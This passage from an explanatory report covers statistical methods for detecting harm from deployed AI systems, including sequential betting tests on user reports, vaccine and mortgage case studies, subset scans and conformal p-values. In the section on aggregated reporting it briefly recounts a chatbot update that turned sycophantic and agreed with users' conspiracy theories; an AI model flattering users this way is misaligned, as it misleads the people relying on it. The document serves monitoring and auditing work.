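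Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that multiplying independent e-values gives another e-value, whereas combining p-values from a sequence usually requires special corrections.

### Small groups, old evidence and copied reports

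Small groups take longer to detect. The table gives the approximate number of reports at which the average tally crosses the threshold, for two groups that each send six times their share of reports. It uses the same 29 groups, α = 0.1 and β = 2, and a constant stake of 1 for the betting test.

| | 5% of users, 30% of reports | 1% of users, 6% of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic Z-test | 45 | 260 |
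| Finite-sample Z-test | 130 | 3,500 |
| Betting test | 48 | 260 |

The betting test needs about 15 reports from either group, but the smaller group takes five times as long to send them. The finite-sample Z-test does far worse because its margin doesn't account for the group's size.

Harm that begins late is also slower to detect. Suppose the group sends 5% of the first 100 reports, in line with its share of users. At a constant stake of 1, ω falls to about −6.8. If the group's share then jumps to 30%, the alarm takes about 105 further reports instead of 48. The adaptive stake reduces this delay because it shrinks while the gambler is losing. An operator could also restart the test after each model update. Every restart is another chance of a false alarm, so the operator would have to divide α among the restarts. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions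 a related tool, the e-detector, for finding when a stream of data changes.

Copied reports are a more serious problem. If the test has just begun, one annoyed user in the group could trigger an alarm by sending nine reports in a row, which add 9 × 0.642 = 5.78. (With the adaptive stake it takes ten.) The guarantee assumes that the next report has at most a 10% chance of coming from the group, whatever has come before. Once somebody starts resubmitting the same complaint, the next report is almost certain to come from their group. Merging duplicates helps, but an analyst can't always recognise them.

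### From reports to harm

Even a correct alarm shows only that a group sends more than its share of the reports. To draw a conclusion about harm, Dai and colleagues compare how readily the group and the whole population report. For each, they divide the probability that someone reports by the probability that someone suffers the harm. Let b be the largest plausible ratio of the group's figure to the population's. If b is 1.25, the group sends at most 25% more reports per harm than average.

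By Bayes' rule, a group's share of reports divided by its share of users equals its reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. Each reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the reports per harm, so:

μ / μ₀ = (relative risk) × (relative reports per harm)

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the left side is at least β and the last factor is at most b, the relative risk is at least β/b. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

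The conclusion fails if one group reports far more readily than others. Suppose a group makes up 5% of users and is harmed at the average rate, but sends three times the average number of reports per harm. It will send 15% of the reports, and a test at β = 2 will eventually flag it, although nothing unusual has happened to its members. The test will probably never flag a group that is harmed at twice the average rate but reports half as readily. An analyst cannot estimate b from the reports alone.

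Some people also report when nothing harmful has happened. To allow for this, Dai and colleagues let T be the reporting rate of harmed members of the group and F that of unharmed members, each divided by the average reporting rate of the whole population. If the test finds that μ is at least βμ₀, and T is greater than F, the proportion of the group that suffered harm is at least

(β − F) / (T − F)

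The paper's example uses β = 1.5, F = 1 and T = 2, so an alarm means that at least half the group was harmed. For rare harms, T is usually much larger. If one user in 1,000 is harmed, a tenth of harmed users report it, and one unharmed user in 100,000 reports harm by mistake, T is about 900. An alarm at β = 1.5 then means only that at least 0.155% of the group was harmed.

### The vaccine study

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government system that accepts reports from patients, health workers and manufacturers. The list had 29 groups defined by sex and age, α was 0.1, and β started at 2. They chose 2 because they assumed that no group's rate of mistaken reports exceeded twice the average reporting rate, so a higher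 ratio would mean that some of the harm was real.

In every run, men aged 18 to 29 were the first group to trigger an alarm. The table shows the date of that alarm in 2021 and the number of reports received by then.

| | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–29, β = 2 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| Men 18–29, β = 3 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |
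| Boys 12–17, β = 2 | 256 (10 May) | 530 (30 May) | 241 (8 May) |

The alarms for boys came later partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. Testing the same data again at a higher β is statistically valid, so an analyst can start with a low β and raise it to find out how large the excess is.

How quickly each test raised an alarm depended partly on the order in which reports arrived. Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times and ran each test at β = 2. After 100 reports, the asymptotic test had raised an alarm in all 100 runs, the betting test in about 80 and the finite-sample test in about 20.

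Later medical studies confirmed that young men were most at risk, so the tests had identified the right group. But Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis. In 2021 someone would first have needed a reason to pick it out, such as the case studies doctors published early that year. The shares of vaccinated people were also approximate. The source gave age and sex separately, so the study multiplied the two shares, which assumes that the split between men and women was the same at every age.

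The comparison alone also can't show that the vaccine caused the myocarditis. Myocarditis is already more common in young men, so they could account for more than their share of reports even if the vaccine had no effect. Vaccine monitoring usually compares reports with the historical rate of the illness, sometimes separately for each group. An AI company has the same problem if one group asks a chatbot about riskier subjects than others do.

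### The mortgage study

The second trial used mortgage decisions instead of medical events. Journalists at The Markup had found large racial disparities in US mortgage approvals in 2019, even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues limited the same federal data to about 183,000 applicants at three large lenders, and defined harm as refusing a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The list contained 115 groups, defined by combinations of race, sex and age.

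The loan decisions were real, but no one had collected complaints about them, so the study simulated the reports. In the most favourable pattern, rejected applicants with healthy finances complained with probability 0.9 and those in the worst financial position with probability 0.1. In another, every rejected applicant complained. The least favourable pattern reversed the first, so most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm.

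The table shows the results at β = 1.6, averaged over 100 random orderings. Each cell gives the number of reports before the first alarm, followed by the true relative risk of the flagged group.

| Who complains most | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 886; 1.68 | 11,755; 1.73 | 4,157; 1.82 |
| All refused applicants equally | 586; 1.69 | 7,410; 1.72 | 2,714; 1.75 |
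| Applicants with poor finances | 271; 1.05 | 4,668; 1.72 | 1,688; 1.71 |

The betting test raised alarms much sooner than the finite-sample Z-test, and the groups it flagged had similar or higher risk. The asymptotic test was faster still, but in the least favourable pattern it flagged groups with only 1.05 times the average harm. This is much lower than the same test's 1.47 at β = 1.4 and 1.58 at β = 1.8, so it may be a misprint.

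The guarantee about relative risk was much weaker than these results. In the least favourable pattern, one group sent 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm. With β = 1.6, the bound is 1.6 / 2.7 = 0.59, which does not show that a flagged group was worse off than average. Yet the groups the betting test flagged had an average relative risk of 1.71. The tests did well because these data contained large disparities, and an analyst without the full loan records could not have checked the result.

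A stronger guarantee takes far more data. In the most favourable pattern, the largest value of b was 1.4, so testing at β = 1.8 ensures a relative risk of at least 1.29. At that setting, the betting test needed 16,425 reports on average to raise an alarm, and in one of the 100 runs it had still not raised one after 40,000. The finite-sample test did not raise an alarm within 40,000 reports in any run.

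### Feedback about generative AI

Neither study used reports about a generative AI system. The nearest evidence is *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), in which Dai, Huang and colleagues analysed doctors' comments on software that turns conversations with patients into medical notes. They grouped the comments by subject retrospectively and did not run a sequential test. The largest group, medication errors such as wrong names and doses, made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments.

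The data covered 50,123 appointments and 470 doctors, but all 467 comments came from only 55 doctors, one of whom wrote 151. Another 67 comments formed a separate group about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist had sent so many. The researchers could not tell whether the software was especially bad at sleep medicine or this specialist was especially willing to complain.

They tried limiting each doctor to ten comments, but a group of 13 sleep-medicine comments remained. These must have come from at least two doctors, so the problem may not have been specific to one doctor. A limit of ten would be too high for the betting test in the worked example, where nine reports are enough.

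Public posts are a larger source. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, collected 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or about emotional attachment to it, became steadily more frequent soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper's proposed monitoring method, PuLSE, would have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. PuLSE finds topics in the posts, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

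This result was also obtained in hindsight, and it reflects what people chose to post about, not how many were harmed. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of users, and an OpenAI report cited in the paper found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages related to companionship or social-emotional issues.

### Aggregated individual reporting

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a permanent system for collecting such experiences. People affected by a particular AI system would report problems to an administrator, which would combine the reports over time and act when they met a stated condition. For example, an alarm from the betting test could trigger a return to an earlier version of the model. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The AI Incident Database doesn't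 qualify, because it mainly records separate news events about many systems.

The paper's argument for combining reports rests partly on two US government databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but according to the paper, no enforcement or legislation is known to have come from analysing the complaints together. VAERS staff look for vaccine side effects that appear unusually often across many reports, and have found several that way. A study by Mozilla shows that the approach can also reveal local harm from an algorithm. Volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English.

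Without such a system, users have to rely on social media. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after releasing it, after many users complained that the model had become sycophantic and agreed with them even when they described conspiracy theories. The fault affected many kinds of users and produced examples funny or shocking enough to share. A fault that affects only a few users and produces dull examples is unlikely to attract the same attention.

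The proposal has weaknesses, several of which its authors acknowledge. Organised groups could flood the system with complaints, as they do with online reviews, while people with genuine problems might not know it exists. Other weaknesses depend on who runs the system. A company can quickly investigate and change its own product, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An outside organisation could publish the findings or go to court, but it might struggle to find long-term funding. Like the public incident databases, it would also usually lack the usage figures that the 2025 test needs.

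## Searching all subsets of count data

A fixed list covers only the groups someone thought of. Suppose a fault affects people who speak Kannada or Hindi and use voice input. If the list contains languages and products but no combinations of the two, reports from people who type will dilute the increase, and the test may raise an alarm very late or not at all.

A subset scan can find such combinations. It needs a score for how far a subset's count exceeds its baseline, and a fast way to find the highest-scoring subset.

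### Two scores

Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, describes two scores that are common in disease surveillance. Both start by adding up the counts of all the segments in a subset S, which gives C, and their baselines, which gives B. The expectation-based Poisson score is

F(S) = C ln(C/B) + B − C if C > B, and 0 otherwise

It compares two explanations of the data. Under the null hypothesis, each count follows a Poisson distribution with its baseline as the mean. Under the alternative, the mean in every segment of the subset is q times the baseline, for some q above 1. The log-likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null is C ln q + B(1 − q). This is largest when q = C/B, and substituting that value gives the formula.

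For example, a subset with 21 flags against a baseline of 9 scores 21 ln(21/9) + 9 − 21 = 5.79. The counts are about 330 times (e to the power 5.79) as probable if the rate has risen by a factor of 2.33 as if nothing has changed. This ratio overstates the evidence because the scan picks both the subset and q to maximise the score, so the alarm threshold has to allow for the search. For the same ratio of flags to baseline, the score also grows with the amount of data. Four flags against a baseline of 2 score 0.77, and 40 against 20 score 7.7.

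The older score, which the statistician Martin Kulldorff published in 1997, compares the subset with everything outside it:

F(S) = C ln(C/B) + (C′ − C) ln((C′ − C)/(B′ − B)) − C′ ln(C′/B′)

if C/B > C′/B′, and 0 otherwise. Here C′ and B′ are the total count and the total baseline of all the segments.

The two scores differ most when a problem is widespread. Suppose an update doubles the flags in every segment of a service with a total baseline of 68. The expectation-based score of the whole service is 136 ln 2 + 68 − 136 = 26.3. Kulldorff's score is zero for every subset, because no part of the service has a higher ratio of flags to baseline than the whole. Speakman, Somanchi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Penalized Fast Subset Scanning* that Kulldorff's score is also weak when a problem affects most segments, since the rates inside and outside the subset are then hard to tell apart.

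An operator with reliable baselines should therefore normally use the expectation-based score. Kulldorff's score is better when a harmless change has raised all the counts together. It also needs only relative baselines, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the score unchanged. Outside researchers could calculate it from each language's share of a chatbot's use, without knowing the total.

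### Ranking the segments

The following five segments have 31 non-empty subsets.

| Segment | Count | Baseline | Count / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 1.80 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 1.11 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 0.88 |
| E | 30 | 33 | 0.91 |

You can find the best subset by ranking the segments by count divided by baseline, which gives the order A, B, C, E, D. You then score the first segment, the first two, the first three and so on.

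| Subset | Count | Baseline | Expectation-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 5.18 |
| AB | 21 | 9 | **5.79** |
| ABC | 41 | 27 | 3.13 |
| ABCE | 71 | 60 | 0.95 |
| ABCDE | 78 | 68 | 0.70 |

AB has the highest score of the five subsets evaluated, and none of the other 26 can score higher. The best subset always consists of the top-ranked segments down to some cutoff, so n segments need only n evaluations. Neill calls this the linear-time subset scanning property, and Kulldorff's score has it too. An exhaustive search of the 97 zip codes would have taken 10²⁰ years, while the ranking method took about 0.04 seconds per day of data.

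The proof shows that any subset that breaks the ranking can be repaired without lowering its score. The subset AC breaks the ranking because it includes segment C (ratio 1.11) but leaves out segment B (1.80). The two possible repairs are dropping C and adding B.

1. Write each subset as a pair of numbers, its count and its baseline. AC is (32, 22). Dropping segment C gives (12, 4), and adding segment B gives (41, 27).
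2. Take a weighted average of the two repaired pairs, with weights that bring the baseline back to 22. The weights are 5/23 and 18/23, and the average count is 34.7. It can never be below the original 32, because averaging in effect exchanges part of a low-ratio segment for an equal amount of baseline from a high-ratio one.
3. At a fixed baseline, a higher count never lowers the score. The averaged pair scores 3.11, and AC scores 1.99.
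4. The score is a convex function, which means that its value at an average of two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. At least one repair must therefore score 3.11 or more. Here both do, with 5.18 for dropping segment C and 3.13 for adding segment B.

Repeating the repair eventually produces a top part of the ranking that scores at least as high as the original subset.

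The guarantee covers only the best subset overall, not the best of a given size. Neill gives the example of one location with 10 cases against a baseline of 1 and another with 100 cases against a baseline of 50. The first has the higher ratio of cases to baseline, but the second has the higher score on its own (19.3 versus 14.0), so an analyst looking for the single highest-scoring location could not rely on the ranking by ratio.

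The right ranking also depends on the distribution. The Poisson score suits rare flags. If a classifier flags a large share of conversations, the binomial distribution fits better because a segment's flagged conversations can't outnumber its total conversations. Speakman and colleagues show that ranking by count over baseline can miss the best subset under the binomial. Their alternative ranks each segment by the largest q at which it still adds to the score. This works for the binomial and for the negative binomial, which allows for overdispersion.

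### Why an unrestricted search finds nonsense

Speed alone doesn't make the search useful. In the earlier example of 500 segments, each with a baseline of four flags, an unrestricted search in an ordinary week would pick the roughly 107 segments that have six or more flags by chance. Their combined score is around 93, while the single segment with 30 flags scores 34 and the ten segments with seven flags apiece have a combined score of 9.2.

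If the segment with 30 flags were present that week, the search would probably include it, but alongside about a hundred others that shared only a high count. Neill describes the same problem on a map, where the highest-scoring "region" might be one zip code in the north-west corner of a county and another in the south-east.

The remedy is to allow only subsets that a single cause could plausibly produce. In disease surveillance, this usually means places that are near each other. Neill's fast localised scan groups each location with its nearest neighbours to make a neighbourhood of k locations, then uses the ranking to find the best subset within it. With 500 segments and neighbourhoods of ten, that takes 5,000 evaluations. The best subset can have an irregular shape because it doesn't have to include every location in the neighbourhood.

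Scanning AI reports requires a substitute for geographic distance. For clusters of conversations, an obvious choice is the distance between the centres of their embeddings, which puts questions about drug doses close to questions about side effects. Languages could count as near if they are related or share a script, and software versions if one closely followed the other. Each choice assumes something about the cause of the harm. A bad update to a medical feature might well affect neighbouring topics, so a scan based on topics could detect it. The same scan would probably have missed Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, while one that grouped requests by server might have found it.

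### Connections and penalties

Some relationships are easier to represent as a graph, which is a set of nodes with lines joining those that are linked. The nodes could be accounts, linked if they share payment details, or applications, linked if they use the same translation component. The scan then searches only connected subsets, in which you can get from any node to any other by following lines without leaving the subset.

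The simple ranking no longer works, because the best connected subset may need a node with a low count to connect the others. In one of Neill's examples, three outer nodes each connect only to a central one. The first two outer nodes each have 10 cases against a baseline of 1, the third has 10 against 10, and the centre has none against 1. The best connected subset is the first two outer nodes plus the centre, even though the centre has the lowest ratio of cases to baseline.

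An algorithm called GraphScan still finds the best connected subset, using a weaker form of the ranking property to discard many candidates without scoring them. Neill reports that it was 450,000 times faster than an earlier exhaustive method on graphs of 30 nodes, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially. A faster variant can handle tens of thousands of nodes, which is closer to the size of a network of accounts, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

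A softer restriction is to lower the scores of unlikely subsets. Speakman and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed penalty for each segment can make any ranking fail. They give three segments with counts and baselines of 5/2, 68/55 and 68/55, and subtract 1 for each segment included. With only the first two available, the best subset is the first alone. With all three available, the best subset is the second and third without the first, so no fixed ranking can produce both answers.

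Their solution relies on the score being a sum of one term per segment when q is fixed. A segment with count c and baseline b contributes c ln q + b(1 − q), plus any bonus or minus any penalty. The best subset for that q contains every segment with a positive contribution. As q rises, each segment's contribution becomes positive at most once and stops being positive at most once, so n segments give at most 2n subsets to score.

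A segment's bonus or penalty should equal ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability, judged in advance, that the segment belongs to the pattern. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 27%. In the five-segment example, this penalty reduces A's score to 4.18 and AB's to 3.79, so A on its own now scores highest.

An operator could give a bonus to segments that the latest update was meant to change and a penalty to those it should not have touched. But faults often appear where nobody expected them, and a large penalty would hide those faults.

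### Patterns that have just begun

A fault that started three weeks ago is easier to detect in three weeks of data than in one, but it would be hard to detect in a full year of data. The scan therefore tries several time windows, all ending in the present. It adds up each segment's counts and baselines over the latest week, the latest two weeks and so on up to some maximum. For each window, it ranks the segments again and finds the best subset. The result is the combination of subset and window with the highest score.

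Suppose a segment with a baseline of four flags a week had 4, 7, 7 and 8 flags over the past four weeks.

| Window | Count | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | 8 | 4 | 1.55 |
| Latest 2 weeks | 15 | 8 | 2.43 |
| Latest 3 weeks | 22 | 12 | **3.33** |
| Latest 4 weeks | 26 | 16 | 2.62 |

The highest-scoring window covers the last three weeks, which suggests when the problem began and which updates to examine. Because every window ends at the present, a burst that finished two months ago won't score highest unless the windows are long enough to include it.

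Because some incidents are reported late, analysts using incident databases have to lower the baselines for recent weeks, or the scan will underestimate every new problem. The basic method also assumes that the same segments are affected throughout the window. For problems that spread, Neill describes a dynamic version that chooses a subset for each time step and gives higher scores to subsets that resemble those just before and after. Researchers applied it to contamination in a water network. A comparable AI case might be a scam that moves from one language to another.

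### Detection results from simulated outbreaks

Neill tested the localised scan on emergency department visits in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2004 and 2005. Ten hospitals supplied the records, which covered 97 zip codes and averaged 44 respiratory cases a day. He inserted 2,000 artificial two-week outbreaks into these counts, in ten regions of different shapes. The outbreaks were small and grew steadily, adding an average of 0.2 cases on the first day and 2.8 on the last in a region that normally had a fifth of the county's cases.

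All methods used the expectation-based score with windows of up to three days and a threshold that gave one false alarm a month. Missed outbreaks counted as taking 14 days to detect. Overlap is the number of cases in both the true and reported regions divided by the number in at least one of them, measured on the last day.

| Search | Average days to detect | Outbreaks detected | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
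| Circles | 9.43 | 79.3% | 50.4% |
| All subsets, unrestricted | 10.25 | 70.8% | 32.0% |
| Subsets of 10 neighbouring zip codes | 7.60 | over 90% | 51.1% |

The unrestricted search did worse than the circles it was meant to improve on, while the restricted search was almost two days faster. The result for ten neighbours is somewhat optimistic because it was the best of 12 settings on these same outbreaks, but every setting from 5 to 45 beat the circles. The restricted search's overlap was hardly better than the circles'. It tended to find the worst-affected zip codes and miss the mildly affected ones, which is useful for raising an alarm but could lead an investigator to underestimate how far a problem has spread.

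In *Fast subset scan for multivariate event detection*, Neill, McFowland and Zheng (2012) extended the scan to several data streams at once. They divided the hospital records into 16 groups of symptoms, such as cough, fever and rash, and inserted 1,000 artificial outbreaks. The scan had to find both the zip codes and the streams affected. For an AI operator, the streams could be types of harm, or sources such as classifier flags, written complaints and poor ratings.

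They compared two ways of combining streams. One adds up the counts and baselines of a chosen set of streams and scores the total, which assumes the rate has risen by the same factor in each. The other, which Kulldorff and colleagues had proposed, scores each stream separately and adds the scores. Both detected outbreaks faster with neighbourhoods than with circles. The gain was 1.5 to 2 days when the outbreak affected only one or two of eight streams, and 0.2 to 1.4 days in the other tests. In a more realistic set of 82 simulated anthrax attacks, where cases rose quickly, the gain was 0.3 or 0.4 days.

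Adding separate scores detected events slightly sooner in some tests but was worse at identifying which streams were involved. In a simpler test on artificial data, with one affected stream and one normal one, it wrongly included the normal stream 63% of the time, compared with 26% for adding the counts. An operator that mainly wants an early alarm might accept these errors, but adding the counts is probably better for one that has to decide which team should investigate.

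A large stream can also hide a signal in a small one. In another artificial test, one stream had a baseline of 2,500 per location and the other had 100, and only the smaller stream contained a signal. Adding the two together worked poorly, but both scans could select the smaller stream and detected the signal well. Poor ratings and written complaints probably differ in volume by at least as much.

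### Subgroups defined by several attributes

Maps matter less for AI systems than the attributes of each conversation, such as language, product, model version, country, type of harm and whether the user spoke or typed. Neill and Kumar (2013) describe the multidimensional subset scan in *Fast Multidimensional Subset Scan for Outbreak Detection and Characterization*. The scan chooses a set of values for each attribute, and the subgroup is every record whose values all fall within those sets. These subgroups are called rectangular because, in a table of two attributes, they cover every cell where a chosen row crosses a chosen column.

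This restriction makes the result easy to describe but leaves many candidate subsets. With four attributes of five values each, there are 31⁴, or about 920,000. The scan therefore improves the choice of values for one attribute at a time. The table below gives invented flags and baselines for the voice fault described at the start of this section.

| | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Kannada | 14 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
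| Hindi | 11 / 5 | 6 / 6 |
| English | 19 / 20 | 31 / 30 |

1. Include both products and rank the languages. Kannada has a ratio of 2.25, Hindi 1.55 and English 1.00. Kannada and Hindi together score highest, at 5.38.
2. Keep those two languages and rank the products. Voice has a ratio of 2.78 and text 1.00. Voice alone scores 9.54.
3. Keep only voice and rank the languages again. Kannada and Hindi are still the best choice, so the search stops.

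The result is "Kannada or Hindi, by voice", a combination that nobody had to list in advance. Unlike the simple ranking, this search can stop at a subgroup that isn't the best overall if no single change improves it. Repeating the search from random starting points makes this less likely. Neill and colleagues could compare their results with the exact answer in the two-way search over zip codes and symptoms. With 50 starts, the score was within 2% of the maximum at least 98% of the time.

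Neill and Kumar tested the method on simulated outbreaks in the same county. When an outbreak affected only children and elderly people of one sex, the scan detected it over a day sooner than the version that ignored age and sex, and its spatial accuracy was 10% higher. The scan took an average of 4.15 seconds per day of data. The advantage depended on the affected people differing enough from the usual patients, so the extra attributes would help little in detecting a fault that affects a cross-section of users.

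Adding attributes also makes cells smaller and baselines less certain, and raises the score that chance alone can produce. An operator would do better to start with a few attributes that correspond to possible causes, such as language, product and model version, than to include every field in the log.

### Harm types arranged in a tree

Types of harm often form a hierarchy. "Medical advice" might divide into wrong doses, wrong diagnoses and missed emergencies, each with further subdivisions. A tree-based scan tests every level together, so it can find a rise confined to one narrow category or spread across several.

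In drug safety, the tree contains medical diagnoses. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes one such tree, which ranges from a single condition (a paralysed bowel) to all diseases of the digestive system. *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection* uses Kulldorff's score without the last term, which is the same for every branch, and replaces the baseline with the number of reports of the same events for all drugs.

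A chatbot's reports could be compared with those about all chatbots. Suppose one chatbot has 200 of 5,000 reports, or 4%, including 5 of the 40 reports of wrong doses, 6 of the 50 of wrong diagnoses and 5 of the 40 of missed emergencies. Kulldorff's full score is between 2.3 and 2.6 for each of these three categories. It is 7.5 for the medical branch that combines them, where the chatbot has 16 of 130 reports.

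This restriction is strict, because there are only about as many candidates as there are branches and end points in the tree. That keeps chance scores low, but harms that share a cause and sit on different branches won't be grouped together. For example, a model that has become too agreeable might give bad medical advice and encourage bad investments, which many harm trees would put on separate branches.

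Tree-based scans are in regular use outside AI. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a review of 44 studies, lists 10 applications to drug safety and 16 to vaccine safety, including some that used voluntary reports. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* describes how researchers in New York City combined time windows with a tree showing how the genomes of patients' samples were related, to look for emerging variants of the COVID-19 virus and clusters of salmonella infection. A family tree of AI models, with fine-tuned versions branching off from the originals, could similarly help find a fault that several products have inherited.

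### Scanning a classifier's errors

The research closest to AI monitoring is on finding subgroups in which a classifier's predictions are wrong. The bias scan, from Zhang and Neill's *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016), uses the same search over several attributes, but compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes instead of counts with baselines.

Let p be the classifier's predicted probability for a record, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The null hypothesis is that every prediction is correct. The alternative is that the true odds in the subgroup, meaning the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event, are q times the predicted odds. The score is the largest value, over all q above 1, of

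ln(q) × (sum of y) − sum of ln(1 − p + qp)

Suppose a safety classifier gives each of 50 conversations a 10% probability of being harmful, and reviewers find that 12 are. The best q is 2.84, and the score is 4.08. To find overestimated risks, the scan uses values of q below 1 instead.

Zhang and Neill applied the scan to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The data covered 6,172 people and gave each a risk group from 1 to 10, which the researchers first converted into probabilities. Defendants with more than five earlier offences reoffended more often than predicted (72% against 60%), and those with none less often (29% against 38%). After adjusting the model for earlier offences, they scanned again and found two more subgroups:

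- Men under 25 had a predicted rate of 50% and an actual rate of 60% (1,101 people).
- Women whose first offence was a misdemeanour, and who were in risk groups 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, had a predicted rate of 38% and an actual rate of 21% (202 people).

The second subgroup is hard to interpret because there is no obvious reason for the error to affect groups 3 and 6 but not 4 and 5. The scan may have picked the groups where chance made the gap look largest. A penalty on complicated subgroups had already removed race and earlier offences from the description, which lowered the score only from 17.0 to 16.0.

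When the researchers searched half of a dataset and checked the result on the other half, the errors were in the same direction but smaller, as expected when a search selects the most extreme subgroup. An operator should likewise check any finding on fresh data before estimating how serious it is.

Zhang and Neill also compared the bias scan with lasso regression, a standard method that selects a few important combinations of attributes. On artificial data, the lasso was better when the error was concentrated in one combination of two or three attributes. When Zhang and Neill spread the same error over several related combinations, the lasso detected about 25% of cases and the bias scan about 60%. A later method, the Conditional Bias Scan in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), uses a similar search.

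An AI company could use the bias scan to find the kinds of conversation in which its safety classifier flags too much or too little. It would need human labels for a sample of conversations, including some that the classifier did not flag. If only flagged conversations were labelled, the scan could find false alarms but not missed harms.

### Applications to AI reports and logs

COMPAS is a prediction tool, not a chatbot, and its data came from a single historical file rather than a stream of reports. Preprints posted since 2025 do not seem to include any subset scan of AI incident reports or production logs. Older or less visible studies may exist, and companies may run such scans without publishing them.

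Part of the difficulty may be that many logs are not yet in a form that can be counted. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide whose contributors include staff of the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, describes how to turn responses, tool calls and other records into structured data, and notes that the field still lacks a standard approach. The guide is mainly for researchers who evaluate AI systems, but an operator would need similar records, with reliable baselines for each segment, before running any of these scans on live traffic.

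## Scanning records without assuming a distribution

The scans described so far need counts, baselines and a distribution such as the Poisson, but much of a monitoring log doesn't fit that form. A classifier score is a number between 0 and 1, the tool a chatbot used is a category, and response times often have a long tail that no standard formula describes well. An analyst can still scan such data by converting each value to a p-value, which measures how unusual it is compared with ordinary records. Every column of the log is then on the same scale, and the scan looks for a subset with too many small p-values.

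### One p-value from 99 ordinary records

Suppose the safety classifier gives a new conversation a score of 0.83. The operator also has the scores of 99 earlier conversations that it takes to be normal, and three of them are 0.83 or higher. The empirical p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference values at least as extreme) / (1 + size of the reference sample) = (1 + 3) / (1 + 99) = 0.04

The extra 1 on the top and bottom counts the new conversation itself. If it is exchangeable with the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 4% chance of ranking in the top four. This holds for any distribution of scores. The extra 1 also rules out a p-value of zero, which 99 examples could not justify. The smallest possible value here is 0.01, and an operator needs at least 9,999 reference records to get p-values as small as 0.0001.

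*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that the guarantee for these p-values holds on average over all the reference samples an analyst might have drawn, but not for each particular sample. With 99 reference records, a new conversation gets a p-value of 0.05 or less if it scores above the fifth-highest of them. On average 5% of normal conversations do, but the standard deviation across reference samples is about two percentage points, so the actual rate for a given operator could easily be 7%.

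That matters little for a single conversation. But an operator that reuses the same 99 records repeats the same error, and sharing the records also makes the p-values dependent on each other. Across 100,000 normal conversations, a rate of 7% instead of 5% would look like overwhelming evidence of a problem. With 9,999 reference records, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 percentage points.

### Scoring a set of p-values

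If nothing unusual is happening, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them fall at or below 0.05 and 1% at or below 0.01. McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, build a general score on this fact. For a subset S with N p-values, let k be the number at or below a cutoff α, where chance would give about Nα. The score is

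F(S) = the maximum, over all α up to some limit, of φ(α, k, N)

φ can be any convex function that rises with k and falls with N and α. By trying many cutoffs, the analyst doesn't have to know in advance whether a problem will produce a few extreme values or many mildly odd ones. Because the score needs only p-values, researchers have also applied it to the activations of neural networks.

A common choice for φ is the Berk-Jones score:

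φ = N × KL(k/N, α), where KL(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far an observed proportion x is from an expected proportion y. The scan counts only an excess of small p-values, so the score is zero if k/N is no larger than α.

Suppose 15 of 100 p-values are at or below 0.05, when we would expect five by chance. Then KL(0.15, 0.05) = 0.15 ln 3 + 0.85 ln(0.85/0.95) = 0.165 − 0.095 = 0.070, and the score is 100 × 0.070 = 7.0. Like the expectation-based Poisson score, this is a log-likelihood ratio. The result is therefore about e^7.0 ≈ 1,100 times as probable if each p-value has a 15% chance of being at or below 0.05 as it is if each has a 5% chance.

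The alternative is Higher Criticism, which counts standard deviations:

φ = (k − Nα) / √(Nα(1 − α))

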